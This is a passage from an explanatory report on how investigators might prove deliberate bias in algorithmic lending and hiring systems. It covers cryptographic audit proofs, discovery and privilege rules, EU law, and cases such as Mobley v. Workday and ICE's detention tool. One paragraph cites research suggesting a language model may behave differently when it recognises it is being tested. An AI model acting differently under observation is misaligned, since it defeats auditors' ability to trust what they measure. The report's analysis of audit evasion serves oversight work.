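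OATH is the more useful of the two against manipulation because it covers the decisions customers actually received. It depends on customers sending truthful records and on nobody colluding. Each record must also include the protected characteristic, and US lenders generally cannot ask about race. To narrow the gap between groups before certification, OATH gives each group its own cut-off. US lenders and employers could not safely do the same, because courts would probably treat it as disparate treatment.

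Language models are much larger, and proofs about them take more computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. It proposes a method that takes milliseconds but relies on weaker assumptions. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) needed 450 seconds of graphics-chip time to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and an ordinary processor could check the proof in about 10 milliseconds.

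Song's commitment covers the deployer's hidden instructions as well as the model, so a deployer could not quietly change them for an audit. But the proof checks only a sample of the computation and is meant to catch a deployer that saves money by running a cheaper model. At the default settings, it can accept a response in which almost half the words differ from what the committed model would have produced. A loan decision may depend on one word, so the proof would not show that the lender had not changed the decision.

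None of these proofs shows how the model became biased. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving a training process as substantially harder than proving an answer, because training runs for a long time and involves random choices. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies only the outcome of training, not the steps, and does so in 41 to 59 seconds. Even a complete proof of training would show only that a model came from the data its developer committed to, and the developer chose those data.

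### What detected manipulation proves

A deployer can blame a biased output on the data, but it can't easily do the same for a separate set of answers given to the auditor, because someone must have expected the real answers to cause trouble. Proof of this manipulation rules out one of the three lenders with the same model, the one that never looked for a gap. It doesn't distinguish the lender that wanted the gap from the one that found it and kept quiet, since both have a reason to hide it, if only to avoid a fine or bad publicity.

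A lender flagged by the two-source test probably knew about its gap, but may not have wanted it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 lenders have a gap between groups. Fifty wanted it, 150 noticed it and did nothing, and 800 never looked. Half of the 50 and half of the 150 manipulate the audit, and the test catches all 100 of them. With a 3% false alarm rate, it also flags 24 of the 800. A flagged lender then has an 81% probability of having known about its gap, up from 20%, and a 20% probability of having wanted it, up from 5%. Repeating the test on fresh cases would remove nearly all the false alarms and raise these probabilities to about 99% and 25%.

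Under *Feeney*, a claimant in a US disparate treatment case would still need to prove more than knowledge. *Reeves*, which allows discrimination to be inferred from an employer's false explanation, could help because a false audit answer is a similar kind of deception. The inference is weaker if the deployer can show that it feared a penalty for an accidental gap. A regulator has another option, because knowingly giving a US federal agency false information on a material point is a crime even if no one discriminated.

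Before drawing any of these conclusions, an investigator has to rule out innocent reasons for the mismatch. Godinot and colleagues recall that Facebook gave researchers data containing errors, and that its algorithm changed without notice during a study in 2020. Vohra and Ravikiran's results suggest that a language model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody at the deployer asked for that. The direction of the mismatches can help rule out data errors, which should run both ways. At the lender with the 0.44 ratio, about 15 of the 19 expected mismatches would be people from group B whom it refused in real life and approved in the audit. But a model that recognises tests could produce the same one-sided pattern, so the investigator would also have to look for an instruction, a software change or a separate system for auditors, and for the person who approved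 it.

Documents can be more direct evidence of intent than statistics. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report, based on internal documents, that Meta tailored what Japanese regulators would find when they searched its ad library for scams. That case did not concern discrimination, but a similar document about a lending model would show that the lender knew what the model's ordinary answers would reveal. If the document also gave the reason for the gap, it could prove that the discrimination was intentional.

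### A bias that never changes its answers

A deployer that planted a bias need not manipulate the audit. The invented lender could refuse everyone with the shopping habit, including the auditor's test cases, and publish a commitment to that model. The decisions it gave the auditor would match those it sent customers, and every cryptographic proof would be valid. The auditor could measure the gap reliably but would have no evidence of whether anyone intended it. If the lender kept the gap just inside the permitted limit, it would also pass the fairness test.

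Every audit described here measures only a property chosen in advance, usually the difference in approval rates between two groups. A lender with equal approval rates for men and women could still turn away older women, and a proof that the overall rates are equal would be correct. Zero-knowledge proofs make this harder to discover because they are designed to reveal nothing beyond the chosen property. This secrecy makes deployers willing to take part, but it also keeps the auditor from seeing which inputs the model uses.

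A commitment can still help an investigator who later obtains the model through legal powers or examines its internals. If the lender published the commitment before it refused the applicant, and proved that the committed model made the decision, the investigator can check that the lender has handed over that model and not a cleaned-up replacement.

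## Who can make a deployer hand over the model and its records?

A commitment to a model helps an investigator only if they can make the deployer produce that model. The deployer's records about the model matter at least as much, because they may show why the model turned out as it did. Courts and regulators in the US and the EU have several powers to demand both. The US and the EU differ most in how they treat a deployer that refuses or says it can't explain its own model.

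### What there is to ask for

The table ranks a deployer's records by how much they usually reveal about intent, starting with the least.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether groups fare differently | Why they do |
| Production logs | Which inputs, model version and rules decided a real case, and whether staff overrode the score | Who chose those rules |
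| Weights (the model's internal numbers) | How the finished model turns inputs into scores | Whether anyone wanted the result |
| Training data and code | The target, labels, inputs and sampling | Whether an odd choice was deliberate |
| Version history | Who changed what, when, and what they discarded | The reason, unless the author noted it |
| Test results | What staff knew about a gap, and when | Whether they welcomed it |
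| Internal messages about design | The reasons people gave each other | Anything that nobody wrote down |

An expert with full access, including the training data and code, could rebuild the system and work out how it discriminates. But the three lenders with the same model could all hand over identical copies of those files, whether they wanted the gap, found it or never looked for it. Their version histories, test results and messages would differ. A test report that predates the refusals shows that a lender knew about the gap, and a message about whom the model should keep out shows that somebody at the lender wanted it.

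People who plan to discriminate may avoid writing it down, so a lack of incriminating messages is weak evidence that the bias was accidental. Version-control software automatically logs the author and time of each change, but the author may describe the change only as "minor fixes". Putting all the records in date order shows what staff did after a test revealed the gap.

The ranking is a rule of thumb. A hand-written line of code that subtracts points for attending a women's college, or a similar instruction to a language model, would be as damaging as most emails.

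### Discovery and trade secrets

In a US lawsuit, the main way to get these records is to demand them in discovery. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits such demands to material that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Mahon Scoles, 2026) tested the fear of many legal writers that companies would defeat such demands by calling their models trade secrets. It examined federal decisions since 2015 in which one side sought information about AI or an algorithm. Judges granted the request at least partly in 35 cases, 21 of them in full, and refused it in 18. They refused 11 of those 18 because the party asking had not shown why the material was relevant.

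US law gives trade secrets no absolute protection from discovery. The company must show that the information is a trade secret and that disclosure could harm it. The other side must then show that the information is relevant and necessary, and the judge weighs the two. Judges usually order disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. The strictest orders let only named lawyers and experts see it.

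*Flores v. Stanford* (2021) shows how specific a request has to be. People seeking parole in New York challenged the parole board's use of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They knew that COMPAS used age, but argued that their expert needed the dataset behind it and two of its statistical models to see whether it gave age too much weight. The judge granted the request. Judges will also order disclosure of design notes. In a 2021 privacy case against Facebook, the court ordered the company to produce Mark Zuckerberg's notebooks, which contained ideas for how its algorithms should work.

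These results are encouraging for claimants, but most of the cases were commercial disputes over patents, software and the like, and all were disagreements that a judge had to settle. In one housing discrimination case on the list, against the tenant-screening firm CoreLogic, the judge refused the request as irrelevant. Mahon Scoles also finds that judges are less willing to order disclosure of a model if people made the final decision, which gives deployers a reason to describe their scores as advisory.

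Some judges refuse to order a company to release source code when it offers documents that explain how the algorithm works. Those documents may be enough to show what a model does, but they are a poor substitute for the code when intent is in dispute, because an explanation prepared for a lawsuit will leave out abandoned versions and the programmers' comments. A claimant should ask for the code and its history.

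Relevance also depends on what the claimant has alleged. Managers' motives have little bearing on a disparate impact claim, so a claimant who brings only that claim may never see their messages. A claimant who alleges disparate treatment can request those messages, but a US complaint must contain enough facts to make its allegations plausible before discovery begins. Mahon Scoles considers this a bigger obstacle than trade secrecy. Paired tests, or a gap that honestly built models seldom produce, may therefore be most useful for getting a lawsuit as far as discovery.

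### Test results behind a lawyer's privilege

In Derek Mobley's case against Workday, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused on May 29, 2026 to make Workday hand over its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares a CV with a job posting. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that she applied attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data. The privilege covered the data, the testing code and the results. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, Workday had run the tests under its lawyers' direction and shown them only to people who needed them for legal advice.

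The ruling gives every deployer a reason to have its lawyers run the tests. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) already suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their existing bias audits. The motive may be innocent, since a company may test more candidly if its opponents won't see the results. But a privileged review hides the record that best distinguishes a deployer that knew about a gap from one that never looked.

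The privilege protects communications, not the facts in them, so a claimant can still ask a manager under oath what the manager knew. But a manager who learned of the gap only from the company's lawyers could probably refuse to repeat what they said. A company that tells the court its tests showed no bias will generally have to produce those tests, even if they would otherwise be privileged.

In the 1990s, Congress gave lenders a narrower protection than attorney-client privilege. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may withhold the results of a voluntary self-test only if it acts to correct any likely violation it finds, a condition attorney-client privilege doesn't have. The protection covers tests that create new data, such as sending fictitious applicants to a branch, but not statistics drawn from existing loan files.

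The same order also dealt with the claimants' request for data on people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that a party has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and that Workday's contracts make the customers the owners of that data.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people suing over age discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored them. Workday also says each customer switches on and configures the features, and that Workday "made none of the decisions they challenge". The claimants could subpoena the employers, but there are hundreds of them. A claimant who sues one employer may need only a single subpoena, to the software firm. In a 2025 case against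 a South Carolina hospital, the judge ordered an outside supplier to produce the algorithm behind a fitness test.

### Records that no longer exist

Retraining can overwrite an old model, and many systems delete their logs after a few months. A company that rents a language model over the internet loses access when the supplier retires it.

A US company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic records it should have kept because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to repair the harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case on that basis, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A claimant who wants to use either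 remedy to help prove deliberate bias must therefore first prove that the company meant to deprive them of the records.

A deployer that still has the records and disobeys an order to produce them takes a greater risk, because the judge can treat the disputed facts as established without finding that the deployer meant to hide anything.

No general US rule requires a company to document how it built a model. Federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for a year, and until the end of the case if someone files a charge. Lenders must keep credit applications and related records for 25 months. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. These rules clearly cover applications and results, but they are much less likely to cover a discarded version of a model or a conversation about why to discard it.

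### Regulators and public records

A regulator can often get records without first filing a lawsuit. Once a worker files a charge, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can subpoena material relevant to the charge, and in *EEOC v. Shell Oil* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that this covers almost anything that might shed light on the allegations. But the agency has to choose to investigate, and several federal agencies have now given up disparate impact claims, so they would need some sign of intent before they begin.

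If the deployer is a public body, anyone can request its records under the federal Freedom of Information Act or a state equivalent. Agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, which often include the supplier's model. They may also withhold internal discussions that preceded a decision, which are the records most likely to show that a bias was deliberate. Contracts, manuals and finished test reports are easier to get. A private bank or employer doesn't have to answer such requests.

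New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that such audits measure only disparate impact, and only for race and gender. They don't cover age or disability, two of the grounds in Mobley's case. An employer could comply fully without disclosing why it chose its tool.

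Few employers have published even that much. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit report they could find by November 2024, and the 44 reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the other companies may be exempt, because the city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

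In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded in an audit that New York City's enforcement was ineffective. Auditors called the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. DLA Piper adds that staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warn employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk.

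The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It also has a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and notes that he can issue subpoenas. He could use one to get test results and messages that the published summaries leave out.

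### Blaming the algorithm in Connecticut

Section 13 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), better known as SB 5, says that an employer's use of automated decision technology "shall not be a defense" to a complaint of discrimination. The section took effect on October 1, 2026. The statute's parts on employment agencies and trade unions have no equivalent provision.

The provision removes an excuse, but the claimant still has the burden of proving that the employer refused them because of a protected characteristic. Courts may also consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including its quality, its results and the employer's response to them. The employer's response bears on intent, and an employer that wants credit for its tests would presumably have to give up any privilege over them.

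SB 5 gives applicants little new access to records. For tools in use from October 1, 2027, employers must disclose the tool's name, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of personal data it uses. They may withhold trade secrets if they say so and explain why. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these disclosure duties.

### Documents and explanations in the EU

European courts generally offer nothing as broad as US discovery, but EU law will require some developers to create records that a US claimant can get only if someone happened to make them. The EU's AI Act applies these duties to high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must document the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and the changes made over its lifetime. They must also keep dated and signed test reports, including tests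 for potentially discriminatory effects. These records contain much of the same information as the version history, test results and design messages in the table. Developers must keep the documentation for ten years, and deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and the training data. They can demand the source code only if it is necessary for their assessment and other checks have proved insufficient. Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation. Someone who planted a bias will not record it in the documentation. But the developer will have committed itself to a stated reason before any dispute began, and an investigator can compare that reason with the code's history.

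A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for hiring, credit and benefits systems, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their developers change the design significantly. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) argues that the Act treats bias as a matter of product safety and leaves discrimination to existing equality law. A developer could therefore satisfy the Act's documentation rules and still lose a discrimination case.

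A refused applicant can ask for an explanation but can't demand the technical file. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives individuals a right to an explanation when a decision is fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated check rated her a poor risk. The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible way, which of her personal data it used and how it used them to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The agency might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome.

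The Court also rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This is similar to a US protective order, except that the applicant's lawyer may never see the material.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. Grozdanovski (2025) considers it the easier route for job applicants but stresses that neither law guarantees disclosure. It is uncertain when people will be able to rely on Article 86, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the main rules for those are postponed.

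Explanations of this kind describe how data led to a result, so by themselves they don't show why a designer chose the data. An applicant could still use one as evidence if it turned out to be false or named an input with no apparent purpose.

### When the deployer refuses or cannot explain

EU equality directives partly make up for claimants' lack of access by dividing the burden of proof. The claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none.

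The Court of Justice first applied this reasoning to an opaque system in *Danfoss* (1989). A Danish employer paid individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training, but its staff could not tell how it set them. Among 157 workers, men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice does not discriminate. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, women would have no effective way to enforce equal pay.

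The claimant in *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for the same software job in Germany and was rejected both times without an interview. She asked to see the file of the person hired. The Court held that she had no right to it, but that a national court could count the employer's refusal to give any information among the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. The national court could also consider that the employer did not dispute that she met the requirements.

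Suppose the invented lender operated in the EU and refused to explain its model. Applicants who could show that it approved 90% of group A and 40% of group B would have a good argument for shifting the burden of proof to the lender. The lender would then have to prove that ethnicity did not influence its decisions or, if the court treated the discrimination as indirect, justify the practice. Either would be hard without test results or design notes.

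The European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive would have gone further, letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant who disobeyed had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

British courts have been more cautious about drawing conclusions from an employer's silence. In *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at the company. When he claimed discrimination, the company did not call the recruiters who had rejected him to testify. The UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal was entitled to draw no conclusion from their absence. A claimant first has to prove facts that point to discrimination, and an employer's failure to give evidence does not necessarily supply them.

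In a US disparate treatment case, the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant throughout. Once the claimant has made an initial case, the employer has to give its reason, which the Supreme Court in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) said must be "clear and reasonably specific". An employer that gives no reason can lose. It is unsettled whether "the model gave you 41" is specific enough when nobody can say what the 41 measured. The rule for lenders is firmer. They must tell refused applicants the specific principal reasons, even if the model they used is complicated.

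Title VII has a provision for opaque decision processes, but it applies only to disparate-impact claims. Claimants normally have to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. If they can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, they may challenge the whole process as one practice.

The main objection to shifting the burden or drawing an adverse inference is that it punishes honest users of complex models. A small employer may have bought a tool in good faith and have no idea how it works, so its inability to explain the tool is very weak evidence of intent. Suppose the probability of deliberate discrimination is 20% beforehand, and that 70% of employers that discriminate on purpose can't explain their model, compared with 60% of other employers. Learning that an employer can't explain its model then raises the probability only to 23%. Destroying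 records after a complaint is much stronger evidence. If 30% of deliberate discriminators do that and only 2% of other employers do, it raises the probability from 20% to 79%. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a court should treat a deployer that destroys its records more harshly than one whose model is merely hard to understand.

This objection is weaker against the Danfoss rule than against an adverse inference about motive. The rule applies only if the claimant also shows a gap, and it rests on who can produce evidence, not on a guess about why the employer is silent. An honest employer can answer the claim without explaining every number in its model. It can show what the tool was built to predict, why it bought the tool, how it tested it and what it did about the results, and it can require the supplier by contract to help. Producing those records takes far less work than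 making a large model readable.

Some honest employers will still lose because they kept poor records. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to adopt by June 2026, partly addresses this. It puts the burden of proof on an employer that has neglected its transparency duties, but not if the employer shows that the breach was minor and plainly unintentional. In the EU, a finding of direct discrimination doesn't imply a bad motive, but a US court that relied on opacity alone would be finding that the employer discriminated on purpose, and could award punitive damages.

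## What proved intent, or failed to, in real disputes?

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) twice altered the software that helps its officers decide whom to detain. Lawsuits eventually revealed when it made both changes and why it made the second. The claimants said officers had stopped considering each person's circumstances, not that ICE had discriminated against a group, but the case still shows what proof of a deliberate change looks like. In three other disputes, over hiring software, student loans and health care, the people who suspected bias had much less evidence.

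### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

Since 2013, ICE officers deciding whether to hold a newly arrested person until an immigration hearing have consulted a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. It adds up points for facts such as a criminal record or how the person entered the country, rates the risk that they will abscond or endanger others, and recommends what to do. At first it could recommend release on a promise to appear, release on bond (a sum the person forfeits by missing the hearing), detention, or referral to a supervisor. Around 2015 ICE removed the bond option. In June 2017 it removed release as well, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor.

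An ICE spokesman admitted to Reuters in June 2018 that the agency had removed the release recommendation from its tool in 2017, and added that officers could overrule the tool. This established how the software had changed, but the claimants' case depended on how officers used it. Both sides accepted that an officer has to consider each person's case. If officers had kept overruling the tool whenever the facts called for it, the change might have made little difference.

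The evidence about officers came from ICE data that the New York Civil Liberties Union requested under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for when ICE refused, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed the data for a new lawsuit, which the group and the Bronx Defenders filed in February 2020. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, reproduced the figures for people whom ICE's tool had rated a low risk on both counts.

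| New York cases rated low risk | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 874 | 322 |
| Released without bond | 348 | 9 |
| Offered bond | 61 | 3 |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

At the earlier rate, officers would have released or offered bond to about 151 of the 322 people in the second period, but they did so for 12. The ACLU's *NYCLU Lawsuit*, the 2020 announcement of the case, reported a fall from 47% to 3%. The 47% includes people offered bond, and including the three offered bond in the second period brings the later figure closer to 4%.

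Hellerstein thought the dispute came down to whether a "no-release policy" existed. A deputy director of the New York office swore that it did not. ICE pointed out that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in the 2019 fiscal year had a conviction or pending charges, which might explain why officers released so few. Hellerstein replied that ICE had not shown that this share changed markedly around 2017, so it could not explain the abrupt drop in releases, and that the office had been arresting more people without criminal records. ICE also objected that the claimants could not produce a memo setting out the policy. He held that they didn't need one, because courts can infer a policy from what an agency does, and said that "the agency cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows".

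At the end of March 2020 he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, barring the New York office from applying any practice stricter than those it had used before June 6, 2017. One of the two named claimants had convictions for drink-driving, and an immigration judge had already refused him bond. His case alone would have proved very little, but the claimants only had to show that officers had stopped making individual decisions, and the pattern across hundreds of cases was strong evidence of that.

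In the lawsuit's one claim about a protected group, the claimants said ICE was ignoring people's disabilities and asked the judge to order officers to consider them. He refused because nobody had produced data showing that officers disregarded disability. The spreadsheet that exposed the policy contained no evidence that officers did so.

The evidence so far showed that something had changed in 2017, but not who wanted it or why. Both came out in a dispute over whether ICE was obeying the injunction. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction*, the claimants' lawyers, Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues (2020), quoted a June 6, 2017 email in which ICE told its field offices that all the tool's recommendations "will now be compliant" with the president's new orders for harsher immigration enforcement. An earlier ICE memo had told staff to release people sparingly.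 This is one side's account of the documents, but the lawyers attached the email, which ICE wrote on the day of the change to tell its staff what the change was for.

The lawyers also obtained the tool's scoring table, and comparing it with the earlier version revealed a change that was much harder to see. Before June 2017, people who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014 received 14 risk points, those who had entered earlier received none, and those whose date of entry was unknown received one. After that, all three groups appear to have received 14. Ten points were enough for a "high risk" rating, so someone who had crossed the border unlawfully in 1995 and never been in trouble since would have gone from zero points to high risk.

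That second change also affects how to read the table of releases. If the scale became stricter, people rated low risk after June 2017 had passed a harder test than those rated low risk before, so officers should, if anything, have released more of them. Outsiders could spot the missing release option from the tool's recommendations alone, but they needed both versions of the scoring table to see the new points.

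In November 2020 Judith Almodovar, an acting assistant director whom ICE had chosen to testify for it, told the lawyers under oath that the New York office had not tried to identify any practices stricter than those before June 2017. The office still used the altered tool and officers still considered its recommendation, which weakened the argument that the tool hardly mattered because officers could overrule it. The only thing the office had added since the injunction was a worksheet for recording reasons. A footnote in the April 2020 version quoted the judge's ban on stricter practices, but by mid-May ICE had replaced it with a general phrase about individual determinations, and Almodovar could not explain why.

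The evidence would not have won a discrimination case, though it includes several of the factors listed in *Arlington Heights*: the timing, the unannounced departure from earlier practice, and a statement of purpose made at the time. It proves that the purpose was to detain more people who might be deportable. A claimant alleging national-origin discrimination would have had to show that officials wanted the change because it would hurt people of a particular national origin, and the email doesn't show that.

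The two sides settled in 2022, and ICE agreed to make individual decisions. In March 2025 the claimants' lawyers went back to court. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), relaying a Law360 report, describes their allegation that between January 2024 and February 2025 the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody, a detention rate of 99.8%. One release at that rate implies roughly 500 people in total. Nearly all of that period fell before the president who had issued the 2017 orders returned to office, so the 2017 email can't be assumed to explain the new figures too. Explaining them would require records from 2024.

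### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley has pleaded intentional discrimination against Workday without success so far, while his disparate impact claims have survived almost all of the company's challenges. The main reason is that rejections can be the starting point for the disparate impact claims but not for the intent claim.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, noting that he had not alleged that Workday knew his race or age, or that he was qualified for the jobs, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). Mobley filled in both gaps. His CV listed a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, and the year he graduated, 1995. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), issued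 that July, Lin accepted that software could infer from those two facts that he was Black and over 40. Mobley also said one of the jobs was the same as the one he was already doing as a contractor at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and Lin accepted that he was qualified.

Derek Mobley submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that nobody read it. Judge Rita Lin found that the timing, together with his more than 100 rejections, was enough to make a disparate impact plausible and to suggest that the software caused it.

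Mobley argued that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects. Lin answered that awareness is not enough to show intent under the appeal court's decisions, as the Supreme Court also held in *Feeney*. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claim and did not let him amend it at that stage, but said he could ask to bring it back if discovery revealed evidence of intent.

This leaves Mobley looking for documents about Workday's motives while pursuing claims that largely don't depend on them. The May 2026 privilege ruling put the most promising records, Workday's own bias tests, out of his reach. But according to Maatman and colleagues, the magistrate judge ordered Workday in the same ruling to hand over the workforce demographic reports it prepares for the government. Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring, so the reports could help show what it knew about disparities.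 If they reveal a disparity, though, Mobley will have better evidence of awareness, and Lin has already held that awareness isn't intent.

The part of the 2024 order most relevant to planted bias discusses a hypothetical from the hearing. Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knows its tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college and sells it to employers who don't know. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the filter to be sued for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be sued either, Lin wrote, it seemed that nobody would be liable. This was one of her reasons for holding that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent. But she said a firm that sells spreadsheets is not an agent just because an employer uses one to filter out everybody over 40, since the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

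Treating the vendor as an agent does not make its intent easier to prove. An applicant facing that imaginary tool would see what Mobley saw, a long run of rejections. Under the 2024 reasoning, the applicant would lose the intent claim at the same point unless other evidence emerged. Testers would probably catch such a crude filter by sending in paired CVs that differed only in the college listed.

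Since then the case has been about impact. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people over 40 opt in to a collective action. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she described the central issue as whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on that age group, a question with the same answer for all of them. One allegation is closer to masking. Mobley says that one Workday product can detect that an employer disfavours people from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. If that's right, the software would pass on an employer's prejudice even if nobody at Workday shared it. Workday's lawyers said the product only connects employers to other firms' AI features, but offered no evidence for this at the time.

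Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, HR Dive reported in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

The ruling of June 22, 2026, which came between the two, did not revive the claim of intent. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes four decisions in it. Claims under California's discrimination law can go ahead, even for people who live elsewhere, because the claimants say Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. A disability claim by Jill Hughes can also go ahead. She alleges that hiring tools pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin threw out another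 claimant's new race claim and a theory that Workday is itself liable as an employer, because the claimants did not have permission to add either.

Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This does little to answer Hughes, because a gap in a CV is part of an applicant's work history but can also be a sign of cancer treatment.

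The parties now dispute whether the claimants can sue together. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says in its filings of November 10, 2026 that the proposed classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. The three features in dispute came from two companies and were trained on different data. The claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the claimants had obtained didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

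The lack of age data is a serious weakness in an age discrimination case, though it results partly from the ruling that Workday did not have to produce its customers' data.

Workday's best argument may be that the claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and the nearly 500 that hadn't. If the software were to blame, one might expect the 112 to have treated them worse. But most applications to large employers end in rejection or silence anyway, so a handful of people's experiences could look much the same whether or not the software was biased. A better test would compare how applicants over and under 40 fared before and after employers switched a feature on partway through the six years, but only the employers have the data for that.

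Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. If the claimants win everything they are now asking for, they can then try to prove that the tools had unjustified effects, but they will not have shown that anyone at Workday intended those effects.

### A lender's fixed rule and untested variable

In July 2025 Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. The details below are the state's allegations, and no court ruled on them.

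The state said that until 2023, Earnest had a "knockout" rule that automatically refused any applicant who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Earnest also scored applicants partly on their college's cohort default rate, the share of its former students who default on their federal loans. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points for this, and so to be refused or offered worse terms. The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects and had failed to give refused applicants accurate reasons.

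Somebody deliberately wrote the knockout rule, but they did not necessarily intend it to be biased. Immigration status isn't a protected characteristic under federal credit law, and lenders may consider it when they assess how they would get their money back. But it is a proxy for national origin, and a lender might adopt the rule out of prejudice, because it worried about borrowers leaving the country, or because a lawyer once suggested it and nobody looked at it again. The state alleged only that the rule created a risk of unequal harm, and did not address whether the bias was deliberate.

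The default rate describes an applicant's fellow students, and the applicant's own income and repayment record would often be a better guide. It is still the more interesting of the two measures because it looks reasonable. A college whose students often fail to repay might well be a bad sign. The problem was publicly known by 2012, when the CFPB and the US Education Department warned in a report on private student loans that using these rates could raise fair lending concerns, since minority students were more likely to attend colleges where the rates were high.

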